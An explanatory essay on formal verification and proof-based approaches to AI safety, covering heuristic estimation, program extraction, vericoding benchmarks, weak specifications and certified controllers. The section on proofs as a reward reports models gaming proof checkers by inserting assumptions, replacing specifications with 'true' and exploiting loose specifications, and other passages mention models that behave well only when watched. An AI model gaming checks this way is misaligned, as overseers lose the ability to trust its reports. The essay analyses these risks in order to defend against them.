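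For example, suppose x in the two-unit network follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit's average output is then 0.40, so the average of y is 0.80, which we can calculate without running the network. The simplest way to estimate the variance of y, a measure of its spread, is to assume that the two units vary independently and add their variances, which gives 0.68. This is too high because whenever one unit is positive the other is zero. Once we know this, we can add a term for the connection, which lowers the estimate to the correct value of 0.36.

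An estimate that assumes independence may need a large revision if the assumption is wrong, whereas a proof never needs this kind of revision. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, while measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total. But if two of the conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher, and the mistake would not be detectable from the original calculation.

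Like a deductive proof, a heuristic argument never infers unseen behaviour from seen behaviour. Suppose a model has 2ⁿ possible inputs, the argument so far suggests an average output of 0, and a check of 100 inputs gives 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average of 1. ARC's method would give 100/2ⁿ, and would move to 1 only when given a structural reason why the other inputs behave the same way. This restriction is meant for models that behave well whenever someone is watching, since a larger test would not expose them.

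ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most roughly as large as the network itself, that allows a "mechanistic" estimate at least as good as random sampling gives in the same time. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. Algorithms would read these explanations, and people might not understand them at all. The principle isn't yet fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

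The best result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates the average output by tracking the means and correlations of the units in each layer, along with further terms for departures from a normal distribution. The paper proves that for networks of fixed depth and sufficient width, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width if the required precision is high enough. The theorem assumes polynomial units instead of ReLUs, but in experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

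The new method does even better on rare events, where sampling is weakest. Using about as much arithmetic as running N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in N to within 30%, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It often took longer to run than sampling, because its developers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

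The method relies on the weights being random. Training introduces specific connections that make a network useful, but the standard terms leave them out. ARC hopes to record these connections during training and supply them to the estimator as advice. It has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs or on how to define the behaviour it wants.

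Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. In *Returning to ARC*, he notes that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model.

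### Replacing the network with a program

If people extract what a network has learned and then stop using the network, its unexplained error no longer matters. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns small networks into Python code. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read a list one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS trains the smallest network that can do a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler form. It then groups the hidden states into clusters, interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour.

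In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four clusters, corresponding to the four combinations of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The extracted program counts the 1s among the two input digits and the carry. It writes down 1 if the count is odd and carries 1 if the count is at least two. This is ordinary column addition, which the network had found from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including those outside the test set. The program doesn't have to match the network exactly for this proof, since people would run the program instead of the network.

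MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 were failures of extraction. In some of these the hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, and in others the network stored information in continuous quantities. One failed task was finding the largest number seen so far. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models. The proof about addition also took manual work and was possible because addition is easy to specify.

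### Tegmark's conjecture

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the researchers behind MIPS, thinks extraction will get easier. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), he conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, and he expects a near-superintelligent network to be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it. People would then deploy the verified code instead of the network.

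He offers no measurements of this fraction. The talk reports success rates for programs that AI writes together with proofs, but those rates measure how often the programs meet their specifications, and a program can do that while containing very little of the network's knowledge. The fraction could also shrink while the amount of extractable knowledge grows. For example, it would halve if the network's total knowledge increased tenfold and the extractable part increased fivefold.

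Current explanations of language models are far from complete. Researchers usually identify a model's features using a stand-in, a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tested stand-ins for five families of open models by rewording sentences. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a word was replaced with a synonym, they concerned workplace culture. An auditor relying on them would have let the reworded request through.

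The paper compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change to a sentence. Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average overlap (features on both lists as a percentage of those on either) of 37% to 79%, depending on the model and the stand-in. Having a language model rephrase the sentence gave 13% to 54%. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word substitutions, so some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Retraining one of GPT-2's stand-ins reduced the proved limit on its error by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording.

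These results don't refute Tegmark's conjecture, which is about what much more intelligent networks could write down themselves. The results concern what today's tools can extract from models that are small by current standards. A more capable AI might also do the slow work of finding explanations, which would remove one obstacle to compact proofs, but it would not help where no short explanation exists.

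His comparison with people suggests that whether knowledge can be written down depends at least as much on the kind of knowledge as on intelligence. People can write down how to add, and MIPS recovered the same method from a network. People are far more intelligent than cats, but they still can't write down how they recognise a pedestrian. A program extracted from a network to recognise pedestrians would have no complete specification to meet.

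## Letting a learned system write programs and checking them by proof

Many programs, unlike a pedestrian detector, have exact specifications. For these, Tegmark proposes *vericoding*, in which a person writes the specification, a learned system writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. People can refuse to run a program without an accepted proof, so they don't have to trust the system or read what it wrote. Tegmark compares the proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check it.

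The scheme is older than language models. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called it *proof-carrying code*. Suppose a user wants to install a packet filter, a small program that selects network messages, in an operating-system kernel, where a faulty program could overwrite other programs' data. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy stating which memory a filter may read and write. The user supplies machine code and a proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel works backwards through the instructions to determine what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, the kernel will reject the result unless the code still obeys the policy.

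The check took 1 to 3 milliseconds and happened only once. The filters then ran without safety checks, which made them faster than filters that used other safety methods. Necula and Lee generated the proofs automatically, but the filters contained no loops, and the two researchers considered proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Language models now do much of the work of generating proofs.

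### A sorting routine

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification:

for any positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the proof is trivial and the checker correctly accepts it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. The specification also has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, so that every number occurs equally often in both. Together, the two requirements allow exactly one output for each list. For example, 3, 1, 3 has to become 1, 3, 3.

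Insertion sort meets both requirements. It starts with an empty list and inserts the input numbers one at a time, each just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. We can prove by induction that the list is always in order and contains exactly the numbers inserted so far. This is true of the empty list. If it is true before an insertion, the new number goes after numbers that are all smaller and before numbers that are all at least as large, so the list stays in order and gains only that number. After the last insertion, the list is therefore an ordered rearrangement of the whole input.

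In Lean, whoever writes a proof has to supply these steps or call procedures that find them. In Dafny, the writer mainly states what remains true after every insertion, and an SMT solver (the kind of program also used to search for counterexamples in neural networks) tries to fill in the rest. This is one reason AI systems initially did much better in Dafny.

The specification doesn't cover speed. Insertion sort takes time that grows with the square of the list's length. Heapsort is much faster on long lists but harder to verify, although *WybeCoder* (2026) presents an AI system that verified it. If the only requirement is a valid proof, insertion sort is just as good and easier to produce.

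### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

A common objection is that computer scientists have proved this kind of verification impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it tests for prime numbers. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, describes how Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI safety in 2021.

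No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever runs a certain harmful function. If one could, we could take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P and then calls the harmful function. The new program calls that function if and only if P eventually stops. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.

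But people don't need to decide the question for every program. A discussion titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of a program consisting only of "return 0", which obviously stops. It also mentions programming languages that accept a program only if it is certain to stop. A proof checker only has to determine whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement, which is easier than the problem in Rice's theorem and can always be done by going through the steps. The checker will reject some safe programs because nobody has supplied a proof, but that is tolerable if the AI can write a different program for the same job.

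Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems, makes a similar reply to critics. He thinks complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so people should design them around formal models from the start. He also argues that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has, but the theorem applies only to statements that are true under every interpretation of the axioms, and some facts about programs are not. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in a consistent set of axioms will never find one, but if the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, this can't be proved from them. Few useful programs are like that, and the advice to design for proof doesn't depend on his claim about the theorem.

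*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) derives a more general limit. It defines a system as safe if the system never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume that it is safe. It proves that no safe and trusted system can match humans on every task, because some tasks, for example in program verification, will have an instance that a person can easily solve and the system can't. A single contrived program is therefore enough to make a system fall short of this standard. The paper acknowledges that real deployments could rely on more practical definitions. Fox (2024) disputes the use of Rice's theorem, and finds that the theorem can't in general be used to settle which traits of AI systems are decidable.

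### How often AI systems succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models usually had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported the benchmark's success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so they are well above what a user of one model could have expected.

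| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust (with the verifier Verus) | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. This compares one model in 2024 with several models combined in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

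The Lean figure is now badly out of date. Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised. In the original set-up, with no reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason, kept its earlier attempts in the conversation and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with fifty. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers ran the models.

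By October 2026, other benchmarks had few unsettled tasks left too. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system that divides a proof among copies of Claude Fable 5, sometimes more than 300. It settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark by proving or disproving each statement. It also settled all 77 classical algorithms in *AlgoVeri*, which had reported a 40.3% success rate for Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny.

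The same system proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Research mathematics followed that October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as Fortnow describes. Finding a proof is often no longer the main obstacle for a self-contained statement, even a very hard one.

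Large or low-level programs are still hard to prove correct. Ganguly and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean and tried to prove 2,000 statements about them, allowing 30 minutes for each. They proved 52.7%. These proofs have to deal with details that mathematicians ignore. For example, a computer's integers have a fixed maximum, so a proof about a program that adds two numbers must also show that their sum never exceeds that maximum.

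*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 complete software projects, each with many specifications for parts that depend on one another. In a simple banking project, for example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project, but it proved all of a project's specifications in only 27 projects. The others could still contain the bugs that their unproved specifications were meant to exclude. The failures were concentrated among specifications that needed a long chain of intermediate results. In the other test runs, agents proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no intermediate result and 50.6% of those whose chain had four or more levels.

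### Specifications that allow too much

Many published specifications have the same defect as the sorting specification that allowed an empty list. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) examined 3,910 verified Dafny programs and found that 85% of the specifications were weak, meaning that they allowed more than one output for some permitted input. In one group of files, 70.2% of the specifications that the benchmark had labelled strong were weak by the same definition.

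The tool gives evidence for every verdict that other people can check. To show that a specification is weak, it makes small changes to a program until it finds a version that still meets the specification but gives a different answer on some input. To show that a specification is strong, it proves from the specification alone that any two outputs allowed for the same input must be equal. The sorting specification would pass this test with the rearrangement requirement and fail without it.

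One of the programs calculates how many rungs a person must add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

A specification may be weak on purpose, as when one for finding a route between two towns allows several routes. A strong specification can also be wrong. For example, a sorting specification that mistakenly requires descending order still allows only one output, so Silva and colleagues' test catches missing requirements but not mistaken ones.

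Sometimes the specification doesn't restrict the result at all. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated an earlier method of generating Python code through Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only general facts about them, such as that they stop. The 99.1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many programs were correct. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either.

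Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separately written specification. Even so, between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, they describe a specification named "MaxCorrect" that accepts any non-negative number as the largest in a list. The reassuring name makes the flaw harder to notice.

### From plain language to logic

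People also write specifications that are wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents attempt the CLEVER benchmark, a set of 161 short descriptions with human-written formal specifications. The agents found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. It is alarming that specialists write so many faulty specifications, but the result also shows that AI systems can help correct them. Where the specification and the rest of the task were sound, the best agent went from description to proved program in 96.2% of cases.

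Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable reading. "Return the largest number in the list", for example, leaves open what to do with an empty list. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the descriptions it had not yet matched to the official specification. Among the 80 tasks with sound specifications, this raised the number of matches only from 61 to 65. When a description is ambiguous, a proof can't determine which reading its author intended, so somebody has to ask the author.

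Models have more trouble translating harder problems into formal specifications. On the competition problems in *VeriContest* (2026), the best model wrote correct ordinary code 97.51% of the time but adequate formal specifications only 57.16% of the time. It found proofs for 13.82% of the problems and completed the whole process for 6.76%. As with the early Lean results, the low proof rate may be due to the set-up, since better set-ups have since raised such rates a great deal. More computing power helps less with specifications that don't capture what was intended, because the proof checker gives no error message for them.

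Programmers can avoid some of this work if they already have a program they trust. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses an existing program as the specification, and an AI agent has to write a faster one and prove that the two are equivalent. For example, a slow insertion sort could be the specification for a fast sorting program. The new program must return the same results as the old one, including any that are wrong.

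### Code outside the proof

Most programmers don't write in Lean, so a proof in Lean is usually about a translation of their code. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model can change the code's meaning when translating it, and uses a mechanical translator from Rust instead. Ganguly and colleagues also translated mechanically, then ran both versions on the same inputs to see whether the results agreed. Of 2,356 programming problems, 2,045 passed every stage. The theorems about the Lean versions are certain, but the evidence that the Rust versions behave the same way comes partly from testing.

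The trusted base also includes the compiler, the processor, any unverified libraries and the rest of the program. If a proof assumes that a list has at least one element, some other part of the code has to ensure that it does. Tegmark says his group is working on the first formally verified messaging app, using Signal. A proof that the app encrypts messages correctly would be valuable, but it would not protect the messages from someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

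### Proofs as a reward

Companies can also use a proof checker during training by rewarding a model whenever the checker accepts its work. David Dalrymple, who runs the safeguarded AI programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, argues for this in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the agency. He says that a checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

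AI systems try to get around the checker. Bursuc and colleagues caught models inserting commands that tell the checker to assume what it should be checking, and had to stop them from replacing a specification with "true". Of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the grader rejected 14% for cheating. Ye and colleagues guard against tricks such as giving the proof checker one definition of a function while the computer runs another. Engineers can block such tricks mechanically. For example, Ganguly and colleagues freeze the statement before the AI starts and accept only proofs whose axioms are all on an approved list.

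These measures don't help with a loose specification, because a program that exploits one still has a valid proof. A model that returns 0 for every ladder would earn the full reward, and training would make it more likely to exploit similar gaps. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that poorly translated the originals. The models had satisfied some of the weak specifications with trivial answers.

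A loose specification is therefore more dangerous when an untrusted learned system writes the code. A human programmer given the ladder specification would probably guess its purpose and return a sensible number. A model that has learned to satisfy specifications with as little work as possible may not, and a model that hides harmful behaviour could put it wherever the specification leaves a choice. A strong specification removes this freedom for the program's outputs, but usually not for its running time or memory use. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler one. All 250 specifications in those cases then had proofs, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The new code was less efficient, but no specification prohibited that, and the agents had broken no rule.

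### Whether verified programs can replace learned systems

Tegmark uses an analogy to argue for deploying verified code instead of powerful neural networks. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it down as a program, which they would then verify, rather than put him in the rocket to steer it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, the testing library that Silva and colleagues used to generate inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making capable AI safe. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He thinks people should use explicit software where it does perform better, but he expects that some tasks will still need learned systems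 and that people will have to manage the risks.

Verification doesn't have to make software uncompetitive. Necula and Lee's filters were faster because of their proofs, and *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* found verified programs that ran faster than the originals. The disadvantage comes from having to write an explicit program. This is no handicap for sorting or encryption, where ordinary programs are already better than neural networks, but it is a severe one for recognising pedestrians or holding a conversation. Tegmark's conjecture that smarter networks can export more of their knowledge implies that fewer such tasks will remain. But Hatfield-Dodds's argument requires only that some economically important ones do, and on present evidence he seems to be right that they will.

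Dalrymple's programme had planned to fund specialised AI for producing proofs, but dropped the plan in November 2025 because he expected general-purpose models to acquire the skill anyway. The results of 2026 support that expectation. He also widened the programme from the control of physical systems to software and hardware, with a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can resist attackers, and he hopes AI will make such software cheaper. A verified firewall could protect people from some uses of dangerous AI without replacing any learned system.

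Even if all the finished software were verified, running the learned system that wrote it could still be unsafe. The agents in Ye and colleagues' experiment could edit files and run commands while they worked. A proof checker examines only the finished program, so the company running the agents still needs other safeguards for what they do while writing it.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a world with only AI tools, and no AI systems that act for themselves, would be unstable. Once a company releases a capable tool, someone can turn it into an agent by adding a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action, expressed as commands for a robot. Those lines could be formally verified, and so could the software that passes the commands to the robot's motors. The robot could still drive into someone, because a learned system chose the commands and nobody proved anything about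 where they would take the robot.

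## Proving limits on a machine steered by a learned controller

To prove that a robot will not drive into someone, engineers need a model of how its commands move it. A car approaching a stationary obstacle needs only a simple one. If the car travels at speed v, its brakes take a time τ to act and then slow it at a rate a, it covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. It can therefore stop in time if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

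d ≥ v²/(2a) + vτ.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the controller always starts full braking before the distance to the obstacle falls below this limit, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the earlier commands were.

On a wet road that allows braking of only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. If it still waits until it is 50 metres from the obstacle to brake, it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s (51 km/h). The old proof is still valid, but it assumes a dry road. Engineers could assume 2.5 m/s² everywhere, which makes the car drive as if every road were wet. They could also have the car estimate its grip, but then the proof depends on the estimate.

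### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A learned controller may issue ten commands a second, and nobody can list every sequence of commands it might choose. A proof can instead use a *barrier function*, which gives each state of the machine a number, h, that is negative in every unsafe state. The proof shows that if h starts at zero or higher, it never becomes negative.

If we ignore the delay, h for the car can be d − v²/(2a), the distance left after an emergency stop. Under full braking, every metre the car travels reduces both d and the remaining braking distance by a metre, so h doesn't change. A car that starts braking when h is zero or above therefore stops before the obstacle.

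The controller needn't brake fully all the time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual condition that h may fall no faster than αh per second, for some chosen constant α. If α is 0.5, a car with 10 metres to spare may lose up to 5 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre to spare may lose up to half a metre per second. The margin can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. If the controller's own commands meet this condition in every state where h is at least zero, the controller is safe. If engineers can show only that some available command meets it in each of those states, h is a *control barrier function*, and something else must ensure that the machine uses such a command.

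A car can satisfy any barrier function about collisions by staying parked, so engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, V, to prove that a machine also reaches its target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the energy of a swinging pendulum as it comes to rest. For example, if a steering controller halves a car's distance x from the centre of its lane every second, V = x² falls by three quarters every second.

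A machine's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it converges on its target. A verifier can check only a limited range of states, so it must also prove that the machine doesn't leave that range. Li and colleagues require that, from every state in a chosen box where V is below some limit ρ, V falls sufficiently and the next state is still in the box. A machine that starts in the box with V below ρ therefore stays in the box and converges.

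*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas, with high values of V now marking danger. V is at most β in every starting state and above β in every unsafe one. Wherever V is at most β and the machine has not reached its goal, V falls by at least ε per step. Suppose β is 10, ε is 0.1 and V is never negative. The machine then has to reach its goal within about 100 steps, because V would by then have fallen to 0. It can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise above 10. Checking those 100 steps directly would require a verifier to analyse 100 linked copies of the network.

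### When chance plays a part

If gusts of wind push a drone about, V may sometimes rise even under a good controller. A *supermartingale* is a quantity that, on average, doesn't rise from one step to the next. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses one to prove that, with probability at least p, a machine reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Its V is never negative, starts at no more than 1, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. Until the machine reaches its goal or V reaches that level, V falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average.

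For p = 99.9999%, V has to be at least a million in the unsafe states. The chance of reaching those states is then at most one in a million, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding £1 million. If the chance were higher, the gambler could end up with more than £1 on average, which fair games don't allow.

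A function that rises from 1 to a million is steep, which makes it hard to verify. The verifier checks a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the function changes) to account for the states in between, so a steeper function needs a finer grid. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. With this change and tighter Lipschitz constants, they prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for systems in which noise acts continuously.

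It would take 3 million test runs without a failure to show that failures are this rare. The certificate requires no runs, but it depends on engineers having described the noise correctly. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to recover part of such a guarantee after the system changes.

### Training a network to find the certificate

Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and these supermartingales are all certificates, which are hard to find but easier to check. Engineers traditionally designed them by hand or searched for them among polynomials. The polynomial search can fail even when a system is stable. *LLM2Cert* (2026) cites a stable system with polynomial equations that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

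*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop that trains a neural network to be the certificate. A learner picks sample states and adjusts the network to reduce violations of the certificate's conditions. A verifier then searches the whole region for a remaining violation, using an SMT solver or a program like α,β-CROWN. Suppose V falls at all 10,000 sampled states but rises at a state between two of them. The verifier returns that state, the learner adds it to the training data, and the loop repeats. It ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists. The loop can also adjust the controller so that it and the certificate fit each other.

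The learner can guess by any method, because a bad guess fails the check. In *LLM2Cert*, language models propose the certificates, and an SMT solver or Lean checks them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the ARIA programme she now directs, Ammann describes the appeal of leaving the search to AI while keeping the checker small and trusted. Some checkers are large programs, however, including α,β-CROWN.

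The loop may also never finish. Li and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the loop often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can end with a network that is hard to verify. They recommend including the verifier's own bounds in the training objective. For a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, this cut verification time to a fifth.

An earlier paper from the same group measured how the method scales. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for nine simulated machines. When a machine had two state variables, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, α,β-CROWN verified the result in about 4 seconds, while an older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and 11 hours. The proof for a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four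 state variables, took 21 hours. On this task the loop never succeeded on its own, but it succeeded every time after a separate first stage had trained a roughly working controller.

With six variables, the proofs were only partial. For the quadrotor in a vertical plane, 58 hours of computation proved that the drone never leaves a certain region once it is inside, but not that it settles at its target. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 variables, there was no proof. The researchers sampled more than a million flights, all of which converged, but a search found states where the Lyapunov function didn't meet its required conditions. The drone won't necessarily crash from those states, but this function can't be used to rule out a crash. The sampled flights support a statistical guarantee of fewer than about 3 failures per million at 95% confidence, for starting states chosen in the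 same way.

Abate mentions a variant that drops the verifier and calculates a statistical guarantee from the training samples. It scales better and doesn't need a complete model of the machine, but it no longer rules out every violation.

### Computing everywhere the machine could go

In *reachability analysis*, which needs no certificate, a program starts with a set of possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every state the machine could be in by the next command, and repeats this for as long as required. The result covers only that length of time, whereas a certificate can cover an unlimited future.

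An annual friendly competition tests programs that do this for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
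| Steer a robot round an obstacle, controller trained for robustness | 4 | 6 s | All four proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| The same task, controller trained normally | 4 | 6 s | Two proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Keep an airplane close to level | 12 | 2 s | Three found a violation |
| Keep an approaching spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No program settled it |

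In the car-following test, a network of five layers with 20 neurons each controls a car travelling at about 30 m/s. The car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly slows down. The programs proved that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s.

The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and simulated flights kept to it. But the calculated set of possible states grew too large to be useful, because each step started from an overestimate and added to it. JuliaReach had to halve the range of starting speeds to prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit. Certificates may suit this problem better. Mandal and colleagues verified certificates for a learned docking controller with a similar speed limit. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*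 (2024) obtained guarantees for two-dimensional docking from certificates but none from reachability analysis. The controllers and starting conditions may differ between these experiments, so the results are not directly comparable.

Some results depend more on how the system is modeled than on the network. Three programs proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range, while another, immrax, found that it fails. In the benchmark, the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one, but immrax models the network as reacting continuously, so both results can be correct for their own models.

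A benchmark related to ACAS Xu, the aircraft system whose networks verifiers can check in isolation, also models a pilot. The networks advise the pilot once a second, and the pilot can respond with any of several accelerations. The aircraft has to stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it would for two of four initial rates of descent. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer to the intruder, they proved it for only one. They found violations in all the other cases.

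None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, and the programs settled essentially the same problems as in 2025. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they analyse only a single pass. A controller's output changes its next input, so the overestimates can build up over many passes.

### Shields

A shield avoids most of this difficulty because engineers can prove properties of the shield and its fallback without explaining the learned controller. Suppose a large neural network controls the car as it approaches the stationary obstacle. The shield checks the distance and speed ten times a second. It passes on the network's command only if the car would still have enough room at the next check to make an emergency stop. Otherwise it cuts the throttle and brakes until the car stops.

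At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the shield lets it hold its speed if the obstacle is at least 52 metres away. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will be travelling at 20.2 m/s by the next check and will need 50.9 metres to stop, so the shield requires 52.9 metres now. The proof is by induction. If the car has enough room at one check, then either the shield brakes, which is safe, or it allows a command that leaves enough room at the next check. As with the thermostat's shield, the proof holds for a network of any size and for any commands it issues, including ones chosen to cause a crash.

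A control barrier function can serve as a more flexible shield. Abate describes how a program can use one to calculate a suitable command at each moment. For example, the program could select the permitted command closest to the network's, so the car would brake early and gently instead of late and at full force.

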